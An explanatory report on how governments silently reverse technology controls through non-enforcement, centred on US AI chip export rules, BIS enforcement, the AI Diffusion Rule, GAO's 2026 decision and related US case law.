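# Non-enforcement as silent policy reversal in technology control regimes

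## How technology controls work and who enforces them

A technology control is a rule that restricts the transfer, possession or development of a technology for security reasons. Western governments used such rules during the Cold War to keep advanced machine tools and computers from the Soviet Union, and since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips from China. Most technology controls are export controls, which apply when an item, or the knowledge needed to make it, passes to a foreign buyer. They largely do not restrict domestic trade.

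A government can rescind a control by removing the rule through the procedure the law prescribes. It can also leave the rule in force but stop applying it, by opening no cases, imposing no fines, or approving whatever exporters ask for. General and lasting non-enforcement amounts to a silent reversal because it changes the control's effect without changing its text. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, pointed out in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

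### Lists, licences and users

Much of the technology that governments control is dual-use, meaning it has civilian applications as well as applications in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement (U.S. Code, 2018). The same processor can train a weather model or a model that picks military targets. A flat ban on such goods would badly damage ordinary trade, so officials sort exports by what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American controls on civilian and dual-use exports, asks exporters these questions in *Steps for Using the EAR*, its guide to the Export Administration Regulations.

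The exporter answers the first question by consulting a control list, a catalogue of technologies with a code for each entry. Every code on the American list has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter then checks a chart with countries along one side and reasons along the other. Unless an exception applies, an X where the two meet means the shipment needs an export licence, which is government permission to send that item to that country or user. This is a destination control, so the same gravity meter may need a licence for one country but not for another.

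End-user controls depend on the recipient, and they cover even goods that are not on the control list. The best known is the Entity List, on which BIS puts foreign firms and people it regards as a security risk. The list quickly becomes outdated if BIS does not update it. In November 2020 the Chinese company Huawei, already on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Honor then resumed partnerships with American suppliers, which required no change to the rules.

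"Export" has a broader meaning in American law than in ordinary speech. It includes releasing source code to a foreign person inside the United States and sending an item from one foreign country to another, which the regulations call a reexport. For some items, a change of user within a foreign country also requires a licence.

### CoCom and BIS

From 1949 to 1994 Western states coordinated their embargoes on communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It was an informal committee in Paris with no treaty, inspectors or courts. Members agreed on common embargo lists and exceptions to them, and each government then wrote the lists into its own law, issued licences and punished its own exporters for violations.

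In Japan, an exporter with a customer in an embargoed country first sent a preliminary application to the trade ministry, MITI. If the case needed CoCom's approval, MITI submitted it to Paris and processed the actual licence application only after a favourable answer. MITI's legal authority to apply the CoCom lists was weak. According to the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied the Japanese system around 1990, MITI refused to let an exhibition in China show nineteen of nearly 3,000 items because of the lists. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court held the refusal illegal, since the trade law then in force allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. MITI went on applying the lists, and exporters rarely objected. The legislature supplied the missing authority in 1987, after a scandal over machine tools sold to the Soviet Union, and MITI's export-control staff rose from 40 to 103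 within about a year. For eighteen years, then, Japan enforced controls without a sound legal basis, the opposite of leaving lawful controls unenforced.

BIS does at national level much of what each CoCom member did for itself, and it both administers and enforces controls. One arm, with 218 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, reviews licences and writes rules, while another, with 247, investigates violations, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). The same political leadership oversees both. BIS does not always write the rules it issues. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to chips that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, as the bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

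The agency's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which the President "shall control" exports to carry out the policy Congress set. But the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section provides only that the Secretary of Commerce "may" impose fines, and the next section grants powers to inspect, subpoena and arrest without requiring anyone to use them. A U.S. Code provision on procedure also exempts most functions under ECRA from the ordinary statute on court review, so an outsider has little chance of forcing the agency to act.

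### Why chips, and what a frontier-model rule is

AI chips became a control point because training a leading model takes thousands of them and because inspectors can count them, unlike algorithms. Few companies can make them, and those companies depend on American technology. Lawmakers behind an amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) justified controls on strategic grounds, arguing that AI is changing the balance of military power and that the United States and its allies are ahead in advanced chips and the tools for making them. American controls had worked mostly by naming Chinese firms until the rule of 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control advanced chips by their capabilities. BIS later revised that rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A compute rule of this kind can cover the chips or access to their computing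 power, since a company may rent what it cannot buy. Controls have also begun to reach models. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A frontier-model rule, by contrast, places a legal duty on the developers of the most capable AI models, for example to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report serious incidents. It need not involve any shipment, so officials depend heavily on what developers tell them.

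### One shipment, from sale to penalty

Suppose a Californian company designs an AI processor, has a factory in Taiwan make it, and sells several hundred to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. American rules apply even if the chips never enter the United States, because the regulations can cover foreign goods made directly with American technology or software, and for advanced computing chips that principle applies worldwide.

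**Classification** is the first step. The seller must find the right entry on the control list, which is 3A090 for the most powerful AI chips, and may do so without asking BIS. The classification depends largely on total processing performance, roughly the chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. Companies design chips to stay within such thresholds. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and lawfully offered the new versions to Chinese customers until BIS changed the test in 2023. If BIS had left the test alone, the control would have stayed in force but restricted less and less. Officials can also stop questioning sellers' classifications, which lets misclassified chips be exported without a licence application.

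**Licence review** follows if the chip and the buyer require it. Sellers have needed a licence to export these chips to Malaysia, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, since 19 November 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS attributed this to a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, in which a controlled item reaches a user or country the rules forbid. Buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. A separate end-use control applies worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence if the seller knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. About 750 Nvidia H100 chips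 provide that much.

BIS circulates the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each recommends approving, denying or returning it. Disagreements go to an interagency committee. The standard that reviewers start from matters a great deal. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change was published in the official gazette, and the law firm Pillsbury summarised it for its clients. But under case-by-case review BIS can spend a year refusing applications or a year approving them, so policy can then change substantially without further notice.

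Licence conditions can disappear even more quietly. Defense officials told GAO of seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the agencies had agreed in committee. BIS acknowledged five, and said that the conditions merely repeated the exporter's own assurances or had no bearing on the transaction. BIS may be right, but the Defense officials learned of the removals only because they were searching old files for precedents while reviewing new applications. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of such removals at all, since even a department that takes part in licensing decisions found out by chance.

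**End-use checks** test whether chips are at the location given in the paperwork. Officials may inspect a buyer before granting a licence or visit after delivery. GAO's figures show 1,509 checks in 2023 against 37,943 licence applications, about one for every 25, which is close to the ratio ten years earlier. An amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) cites more than 1,400 checks in fiscal 2024 and more than 45,000 applications in 2024, or about one for every 32. These ratios give only a rough sense of scale, because a check need not concern a recent licence and many licences cover goods far less sensitive than AI chips. In July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad, and it has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China at all.

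**Investigation** begins when a check fails, a tip arrives or shipping records look odd. BIS has few agents, but they can demand records, issue subpoenas, search cargo, work undercover and make arrests. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee as head of BIS that the enforcement unit had 299 positions and more cases and leads than it could handle. Kessler had a reason to stress the shortage, having asked Congress to raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, and GAO had found a year earlier that BIS could not produce the model behind its staffing estimates. The backlog is still believable, because yearly additions to the Entity List rose by 151 per cent between 2013 and 2023, while enforcement positions grew by 44 per cent from 2013 to 2024. Someone therefore has to choose which leads to pursue, and outsiders cannot tell whether a supervisor dropped a single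 lead or told staff to drop every lead of that kind.

**Referral to prosecutors** gives the Justice Department the decision on whether to bring criminal charges. BIS agents work with the department on these charges, which require a wilful violation and carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors can decline a case, so both the Commerce and Justice departments must choose to pursue it. Agents recently helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia, the same route as in the imagined sale.

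BIS can pursue penalties without a prosecutor, including fines, the loss of a licence and a ban on exporting. ECRA set the maximum fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the first figure has since risen to about $374,000, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. If a smuggler has a 30 per cent profit margin and risks only a fine of twice the sale price, smuggling is profitable on average whenever the chance of punishment is below 15 per cent, and if that chance is zero, the size of the maximum fine makes no difference.

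Kessler says total BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and credits the change of administration. Annual totals are a poor guide to what the agency is doing in a given year because cases take so long. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. At that pace, an agency that stopped opening cases today could keep announcing large fines for years.

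## When non-enforcement amounts to a change of policy

An agency may stop opening cases because it has lost its investigators, is pursuing something more dangerous, or has given up on the rule. Only the last is a change of policy. Non-enforcement is a silent reversal when it changes a control's effect generally rather than in particular cases, officials chose it rather than lacked the means to enforce the control, it lasts, and the legal text remains in force.

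### The four tests

Suppose a country requires a licence to export powerful industrial lasers. Exporters could become wholly or partly free of the rule in at least six ways.

| What happens | Invented example | General? | Chosen? | Lasting? | Text in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reversal | The trade minister tells inspectors to close every laser case. Three years later they have opened no new ones. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
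| Prioritisation | Inspectors take sales to foreign armies first and reach sales to universities when they have time. | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Incapacity | Both laser specialists retire, and the ministry cannot find anyone to replace them. | Yes | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Waiver | The minister uses a clause in the law to exempt one hospital in an allied country. | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
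| Published stay | A notice in the official gazette suspends the rule until 1 June. | Yes | Yes | No | Suspended |
| Open repeal | The minister removes the rule by the procedure the law prescribes. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether non-enforcement is general depends on how broadly one defines the category of sales. If inspectors never check sales to universities, and sellers notice, the rule has lapsed for those sales, though it still applies to sales to armies. Prioritisation leaves every seller with some chance of punishment, so inspectors are no longer just prioritising once a whole class of forbidden sales becomes safe. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (Velikonja 2018) draws a similar line in American law, arguing that agencies can defend even large changes in enforcement as reasoned policy, unless they adopt a "prospective categorical program of nonenforcement".

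BIS describes its choices as prioritisation. Peters (2026), who heads the bureau's enforcement arm, told a House subcommittee that resources were "spread thin" and that staff had concentrated on areas where cases would deter most. Choosing cases for their deterrent effect can help make a rule work with few agents. But Peters was also asking Congress for money, and did not say in the testimony which areas staff had left alone.

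The second test, whether non-enforcement was chosen or forced, is the hardest to apply from outside. In *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the law firm Miller & Chevalier judged that the bureau had mostly been less active in the eighteen months after President Trump returned to office than in the four years before. It handled licence applications more slowly and engaged less with the public. The firm pointed to heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other factors. Those look like constraints on the bureau, but a government's leaders have some say in both. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, warns that governments can withdraw resources deliberately to avoid enforcement.

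Leaders' response to a shortage and the pattern of neglected cases both help show whether the shortage explains non-enforcement. According to Peters, the President's 2026 budget proposal included 123 per cent more money for export enforcement, which counts against the idea that the administration wanted too few agents. Holland observes that where a state simply lacks staff or money, enforcement is weak in every area. A general shortage is therefore a poor explanation if a ministry stops bringing laser cases but keeps prosecuting sellers of radar parts. This pattern is weaker evidence when the neglected cases need rare expertise, as in the example of the two specialists who retire.

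Non-enforcement can reasonably be treated as lasting when officials name no end date and it continues after whatever prompted it has ended. No fixed number of months is required. If inspectors stop work during a strike and return afterwards, the policy has not changed. Under this test, nobody can be sure of a silent reversal on its first day, because the minister's order to close the laser cases looks the same whether it will last a month or a decade. A published stay removes some of that doubt by giving an end date, as BIS did when it suspended its Affiliates Rule in November 2025, although a government can always renew a stay.

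The official gazette usually shows whether the text remains in force. Waivers need more care, because the minister who exempts the hospital is applying the law, which contains the power to exempt, and the hospital's supplier breaks no rule. Legislatures sometimes go further and let an agency remove the legal force of whole provisions, a power that Deacon calls "administrative forbearance". Once an agency lawfully uses this power, the provision binds nobody, so the result is closer to repeal than to neglect.

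Licensing can also reverse a policy. If the laser ministry approved every application for three years, whoever the buyer, it would have abandoned the control as thoroughly as if it had stopped investigating, even though exporters still had to apply. Exporters would be legally safer, however, because a licence makes the sale lawful, whereas shipping without one is illegal even if inspectors ignore it.

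### Announced, unannounced and concealed

Publicity works better as a separate scale than as one of the tests, because a government can abandon a rule publicly or quietly without changing its text. A reversal is announced if officials tell the public about it, as the Obama administration did in 2012 when it stopped deporting many young people who had come to the United States as children without legal status. A reversal is unannounced if officials make no statement but do not hide the facts, so that someone who counted cases could discover it. It is concealed if officials take steps to keep others from finding out. The laser minister could announce the reversal in a press release, leave it unannounced by only sending staff a memo, or conceal it by giving the order by telephone while assuring parliament that inspectors were as busy as ever.

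A policy reversal announced by press release can still be silent in the sense that the text of the law stays the same. The prohibition remains in the regulations, and officials can resume enforcing it without publishing anything. In *District of Columbia v. Thompson* (1953), the US Supreme Court considered laws of 1872 and 1873 that barred restaurants in Washington from discriminating. The authorities had long since stopped enforcing them. According to the summary of the decision in the U.S. Reports, the executive's failure to enforce a law "does not result in its modification or repeal". The same reasoning implies that a press release cannot repeal an export control.

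### Drift, forbearance and deregulation

Political scientists and lawyers have studied several things that resemble silent reversal, the broadest of which is policy drift. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, defined it as "changes in the operation or effect of policies" without significant changes in their structure. One of his examples is a clause in a 1974 American law that exempted employers who paid directly for their workers' health care from state regulation. Few people noticed the clause at the time. Corporations then rushed to set up health plans of this kind, and to keep them exempt they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause.

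Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, count a change in a policy's effects as drift only if it happens "without a change in formal rules (or their interpretation)", because circumstances outside the policy have changed. Something close to this happened to the chip controls when Nvidia redesigned its processors to fit under the 2022 thresholds and BIS took a year to change the test. They also include cases where an agency's inspectors fail to keep pace with the activity they regulate, as in the laser example, where officials lack the capacity to enforce the rules. The minister's order does not fit this definition, because the lasers, buyers and sellers stay the same and only the officials' conduct changes.

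Hacker also discusses conversion, a term he takes from the political scientist Kathleen Thelen for redirecting an existing policy to new purposes. He expects it where a policy leaves officials wide discretion and the political system makes formal change difficult. Export controls give officials wide discretion, but formal change is often not difficult, because BIS writes its own regulations and can rescind many of them without a vote in Congress. Under Hacker's scheme, an agency in that position should revise the rule, so the scheme doesn't explain why the agency sometimes keeps a rule without enforcing it. One possible explanation is that the agency can still use an unenforced rule as a threat.

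Holland defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". The state must be able to enforce the law, since otherwise its enforcement is merely weak, and a political actor must choose not to enforce it. The state must also remain free to resume enforcement, which distinguishes forbearance from an amnesty or legalisation. Because offenders know that leniency can end, politicians gain leverage over them. Holland developed the idea from cases of squatters, street vendors and unlicensed taxi drivers in Latin America, and later, in *Forbearance* (2016), proposed ways to distinguish governments that are unable to enforce the law from those that are unwilling.

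Forbearance, like silent reversal, is deliberate and leaves the text of the rule in place. Holland's definition of forbearance is wider in one respect, because it includes favours to individuals. She quotes a line often credited to the Brazilian president Getúlio Vargas: "For my friends, everything; for my enemies, the law." A single dropped case would therefore count as forbearance, but it would not be general enough to count as silent reversal. Her definition is also narrower, because it excludes a state that has neglected a rule for so long that it can no longer resume enforcement at will. A silent reversal might begin as forbearance and become that kind of neglect once the ministry has dismissed its laser inspectors and thrown away their files.

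Her account of motive also transfers poorly to export controls. In her survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 per cent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Leniency of that sort wins votes because voters can see it, but few voters export controlled goods such as lasers. Export controls seem more likely to fit the older view, which Holland argues against, that those who profit from breaking a rule lobby or use their connections to stop enforcement.

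Legal scholars call something close to silent reversal "deregulation through nonenforcement." Deacon (2010), in a paper of that title, used examples from the George W. Bush administration to argue that the law encourages the practice. Courts review new rules but presume that they cannot review an agency's refusal to prosecute. An administration that wants less regulation therefore has a reason to pursue it through enforcement decisions, which are harder for the public to see. Deacon proposed that courts review formal rulemaking less strictly, so that administrations have less reason to avoid it. Velikonja would instead have agencies explain any significant increase or decrease in enforcement, so that the press and Congress could compare the explanations with what the agencies do.

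Deacon's main objection, that the public cannot see the decision, is weaker when officials announce the reversal. His explanation also assumes that the government wants to lighten regulation, but a government may stop enforcing an export control for reasons that have little to do with regulation, such as helping an ally or securing a trade deal. And "deregulation" suggests that firms are now free to do what the rule forbids, even though that is still illegal.

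### Desuetude

Under the doctrine of desuetude, a law can lapse through disuse, which would free the people it binds. The doctrine goes back to Roman law, which held that the people could abolish a statute by tacit consent as well as by a vote. American courts have mostly rejected it. Chivers (1992), in *Desuetude, Due Process, and the Scarlet Letter Revisited*, calls the prevailing position the "American Rule", under which disuse gives a court no power to nullify or disregard a statute.

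West Virginia is an exception. In 1987 Charles Printz, a lawyer there, tried to arrange for an employee who had embezzled from Printz's father's oil company to repay the money instead of facing prosecution. A 1923 state law made such bargains a crime. In *Legal Ethics v. Printz* (Neely 1992), the state's highest court held the law void insofar as it stopped victims from seeking their money back. The last reported prosecution under it was in 1938.

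Neely set three conditions. The statute must forbid only acts that are wrong because the law says so, not acts that are wrong in themselves. People must have violated it openly and pervasively for a long period. And there must have been "a conspicuous policy of nonenforcement". The reasoning is based on fair warning, since a person whom the state singles out after decades of inaction could not have known that prosecution was possible. The legislature can bring the statute back by passing it again.

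It would be hard to show that an unenforced export control meets these conditions, even in a court that accepted them. Violations are rarely open, because smugglers hide what they do. A concealed reversal is by definition not conspicuous. Eighteen months or three years is short compared with the half-century in the Printz case. A seller might also have trouble showing that arming a hostile state is wrong only because a regulation prohibits it. Silent reversal therefore describes the period when law and practice differ, and desuetude describes a possible end to that period, when the law changes to match practice.

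### What a firm risks under an unenforced rule

The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to make a forbidden sale. In the simplest model, a firm breaks a rule when its gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a $50 million sale would bring a profit of $30 million, and the maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the sale, or $100 million. The expected penalty exceeds the profit only if the probability of punishment is above 30 per cent. In general, with this maximum, the probability must be above half the profit margin to deter the sale.

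The invented maximum matches the current ceiling under ECRA. The flat alternative, about $374,000, normally rises with inflation each year, but *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (Baker McKenzie, 2026) reports that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment. Peters argued that ECRA's penalties are too low to deter and contrasted the flat figure with about $1.2 million under the law on arms exports. That contrast matters only for small sales, because twice the transaction's value exceeds ECRA's flat figure once a sale is worth more than about $187,000.

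Suppose the government stops enforcing the rule, so the current probability of punishment is zero. After a repeal, the firm would make the sale and keep its $30 million. Under non-enforcement, the sale is still a violation, and a later government may punish it. If *q* is the probability of that, the firm's expected gain is $30 million minus *q* × $100 million. A 10 per cent chance cuts the expected gain to $20 million. Above 30 per cent, the sale loses money on average, even though nobody is enforcing the rule when the firm makes it.

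The firm pays a fine only if a later government wants to enforce the rule, learns of the sale, and wins a case before the time limit runs out. If the chance of each were one half, *q* would be 12.5 per cent. Fines also arrive late, so the firm would discount them. At 8 per cent a year, a $100 million fine due in five years is equivalent to a cost of about $68 million today, which raises the break-even probability from 30 to 44 per cent.

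Delays of that length occur. Applied Materials (2026), which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to China between November 2020 and July 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) valued the goods at about $126 million, so the penalty was the maximum, twice their value. The company attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. The case shows that one administration will penalize sales made under another. It is not a precedent for punishing sales made under a silent reversal, because nobody had suspended enforcement when the company made the shipments.

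Most violators pay far less than the maximum. The legal publisher LexBlog notes that BIS usually reduces penalties for mitigating factors, often by a great deal. In 2024 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 for shipping $17.1 million of wafers to a Chinese company, according to Supply Chain Dive, or about 3 per cent of their value. At that rate the fine on the $50 million sale would be roughly $1.5 million, and the firm would still be more than $28 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. A firm that broke the rule on purpose could expect harsher treatment, but the 30 per cent threshold is best read as the lowest probability of a fine that could deter it through fines alone.

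Congress is considering higher maximum penalties. A House bill published by the U.S. Congress would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. The Senate version went to committee on 24 June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026), and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) described higher fines as still pending in September. With no enforcement today, a higher maximum would deter sellers only through fear of enforcement by a later government. For the $50 million sale, the maximum would rise to $200 million, and the value of *q* needed to stop the sale would halve to 15 per cent.

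The model has so far assumed that firms value a gamble at its average payoff, but cautious firms value it at less. Selling under non-enforcement means a gain of $30 million if no punishment follows and a loss of $70 million if it does. Suppose *q*, the probability of punishment, is 20 per cent. A firm that cares only about averages expects to gain $10 million and sells. Another firm might count each dollar lost as heavily as three dollars gained. It would weigh an expected gain of $24 million against an expected loss that counts as $42 million, and refuse. It would sell only if *q* were below 12.5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the first firm. Both firms would sell after a repeal.

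The people who approve a sale have reasons for caution besides the risk of a fine. Individuals can go to prison for deliberate violations. After the Applied Materials settlement, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked for the company. A firm can also lose the right to export altogether, which for a chipmaker could cost more than any fine.

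How officials publicise a reversal also affects these calculations. A seller who relied on a press release can later argue that it had no fair warning, while one who relied on a quiet word from an official may have no evidence to show a court. A concealed reversal should therefore attract mainly firms with good connections or a high tolerance for risk. Careful competitors that would have entered the market after a repeal stay out, and may not even know the opportunity exists.

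## What the law allows when an executive stops enforcing

American judges rarely order an executive to enforce a rule, so they rarely decide whether the executive was entitled to stop. Most of the law on the subject concerns who may complain and to whom. Companies have to work out for themselves how far they can rely on an official promise of leniency.

### Suing an agency for doing nothing

The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because the agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions. The agency declined, and the prisoners sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets out how federal agencies make rules and when courts may review their decisions. All nine Supreme Court justices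 ruled against the prisoners.

The APA excludes from judicial review any action "committed to agency discretion by law", and the majority in Heckler v. Chaney presumed that a decision not to enforce belongs in that category. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that an agency has to judge whether it would win a case and whether its money would do more good elsewhere, and that it knows more about both than a judge does. He added that an agency that declines to act coerces nobody and gives a court nothing as definite to examine as an enforcement case.

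The presumption does not hold if Congress has told the agency when to enforce. Rehnquist's example was a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about an election, and "shall" sue if the Secretary finds probable cause. The food and drug statute merely authorised investigations. ECRA is closer to the drug statute because it says the Secretary of Commerce "may" impose fines, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that Congress had taken the choice away from BIS.

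In a footnote, Rehnquist wrote that the Court was not deciding whether judges could review an agency's policy when the agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its statutory duties. Justice Brennan, who joined the majority, listed other situations he thought remained open, including an agency that "has refused to enforce a regulation lawfully promulgated and still in effect". That was almost exactly the situation of the AI Diffusion Rule between May 2025 and November 2026, but no other justice signed Brennan's concurrence.

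Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption was a mistake. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce as they review other decisions, while deferring to an agency that was choosing how to spend limited resources. Commerce would have had trouble under that approach because it justified not enforcing the chip rule by calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", not by citing a shortage of agents.

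### Who may sue

In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told its officers to concentrate on arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent illegal entrants. Texas and Louisiana sued, pointing to two statutes under which the department "shall" arrest certain other noncitizens. A trial court found that the policy cost the states money for prisons, health care and schooling. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices nevertheless held that the states lacked standing, the right to bring the case.

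Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on a 1973 decision about a state that declined to prosecute some parents for unpaid child support. The Court had held that people who are neither being prosecuted nor threatened with prosecution have no legal interest in the prosecution of someone else. Kavanaugh added that the executive never has enough staff to arrest everyone Congress has told it to arrest. All five administrations since 1996 had set priorities under the same two statutes.

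The majority left five situations open, and two of them matter for technology controls. In the first, Congress specifically authorises certain people to sue over weak enforcement and judges to order more of it. In the second, the executive has "wholly abandoned" its duties, the possibility raised in Rehnquist's footnote. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Barrett, questioned whether this second exception meant much, since the states had accused the President of failing to execute the law and the majority still treated them as not having made the argument.

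Non-enforcement of a chip rule would be even harder to challenge in court. Texas could at least document its costs. If BIS lets processors reach a forbidden data centre, the harm is a somewhat greater danger to the whole country, and courts usually refuse to hear one person's complaint about an injury that everyone shares. The likeliest plaintiff is a company that obeyed the rule and lost a sale to one that did not, but even that company would be asking the government to pursue somebody else. States are no better placed. The Congressional Research Service judged in *Supreme Court Limits States' Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies* that the ruling would probably also limit their challenges to federal enforcement on other subjects.

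### The exemption for export controls

ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review is a further obstacle to suits over export controls. Rehnquist's footnote interprets provisions of the APA that the exemption makes inapplicable, so a plaintiff who accused BIS of abdicating its duties could not rely on the footnote directly. A claim that officials had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers might survive, but courts seldom grant such claims, and inaction is hard to describe as an excess of power.

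The same section of ECRA exempts BIS from the APA's rule-making procedures. Most agencies must publish a proposal and consider comments before they repeal a rule, but BIS can skip that stage. It did so in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended until 10 January 2027 the suspension of a rule applying Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed firms.

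Procedure is therefore a poor explanation for why Commerce left the AI Diffusion Rule in force for eighteen months without enforcing it. Morrison Foerster reported that when BIS rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, the rescission took effect on publication and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards. BIS could have done the same in May 2025. It may have wanted a replacement ready first, but nothing in ECRA required it to wait for one.

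### The GAO decision of May 2026

With the courts an unlikely forum, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO on 19 November 2025 whether the Commerce press release of May 2025 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). The 1996 act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to pass a resolution disapproving the rule, but the President must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto.

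Commerce gave its views on 30 January 2026, and GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026, B-337935), on 12 May. The decision first separates two things that Commerce had announced together. One was a plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce had published two versions of its announcement, one saying it had "announced" the rescission and the other that it had "initiated" it, and it told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO accepted this. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and Congress had no completed rescission to review.

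The other announcement was that Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule. Commerce argued that the announcement was not a final action because it only informed the public how the department meant to use its discretion while it worked on a replacement. It cited a 2018 appeals-court decision under which an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. GAO answered that courts use that test to decide when a private party may sue, and that Congress's right to review rules does not depend on it.

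GAO also saw nothing provisional about Commerce's instruction to staff. In 2024, GAO had agreed that a standards agency's draft guidance, which the agency had published for comment and intended to revise, was an interim step. Commerce had published no draft, invited no comments, and could not name any procedure that the instruction was part of.

The press release also met the CRA's definition of a rule, which comes from the APA, because it was an agency statement that applied to every exporter from that day forward and changed policy. The CRA has three exceptions. The first two, for rules about named parties and rules about an agency's own management, did not apply. Commerce relied on earlier GAO decisions to argue for the third, which covers internal procedure that does not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders.

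One GAO decision concerned the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of 2018, under which prosecutors charged people for illegal entry whom earlier administrations had left alone. GAO decided that the department was only redirecting its prosecutors, because a statute already made the conduct a crime. Another concerned the Migrant Protection Protocols, a programme that returned some migrants to Mexico to await hearings. Homeland Security ended the programme and went back to deciding case by case. GAO reasoned that immigration law still determined whether each migrant could be admitted, wherever that person waited.

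GAO itself raised a third decision, the closest to what Commerce had done. The Education Department had given student-loan borrowers a twelve-month "on-ramp", during which it would not treat missed payments as defaults or report them to credit bureaus. This changed only when the department would check compliance. Borrowers still owed every payment, interest kept accruing, and penalties would return when the year ended.

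GAO concluded that Commerce had gone further, because it had decided that a whole rule would have no effect on anyone and had set no date for enforcement to resume. GAO found a better parallel in its January 2026 decision on the National Credit Union Administration, which had used a press statement to tell some credit unions that they no longer had to report their income from overdraft fees. Commerce had also weakened its own position by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which purely internal matters do not usually have.

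GAO's reasoning is open to challenge because it held both that Commerce had altered exporters' obligations and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. If the rule was in effect, exporters had the same legal obligations as before, just as the student borrowers did. GAO answered that the obligations "no longer function in practice". That is a judgement about effects, and it depends on how broad the instruction was and on its having no end date. Both features also help distinguish a silent reversal from ordinary discretion.

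### What followed

GAO could not act on its conclusion. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything, and that the CRA bars courts from reviewing agencies' compliance with the act. Formally, the non-enforcement policy could not take effect until Commerce submitted it to Congress, but officials do not need a legally effective policy to leave cases unopened.

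When the law firm Pillsbury wrote about the decision, BIS had not submitted the press release or indicated whether it would. Nineteen days after the decision, BIS restated the non-enforcement policy, with limits, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

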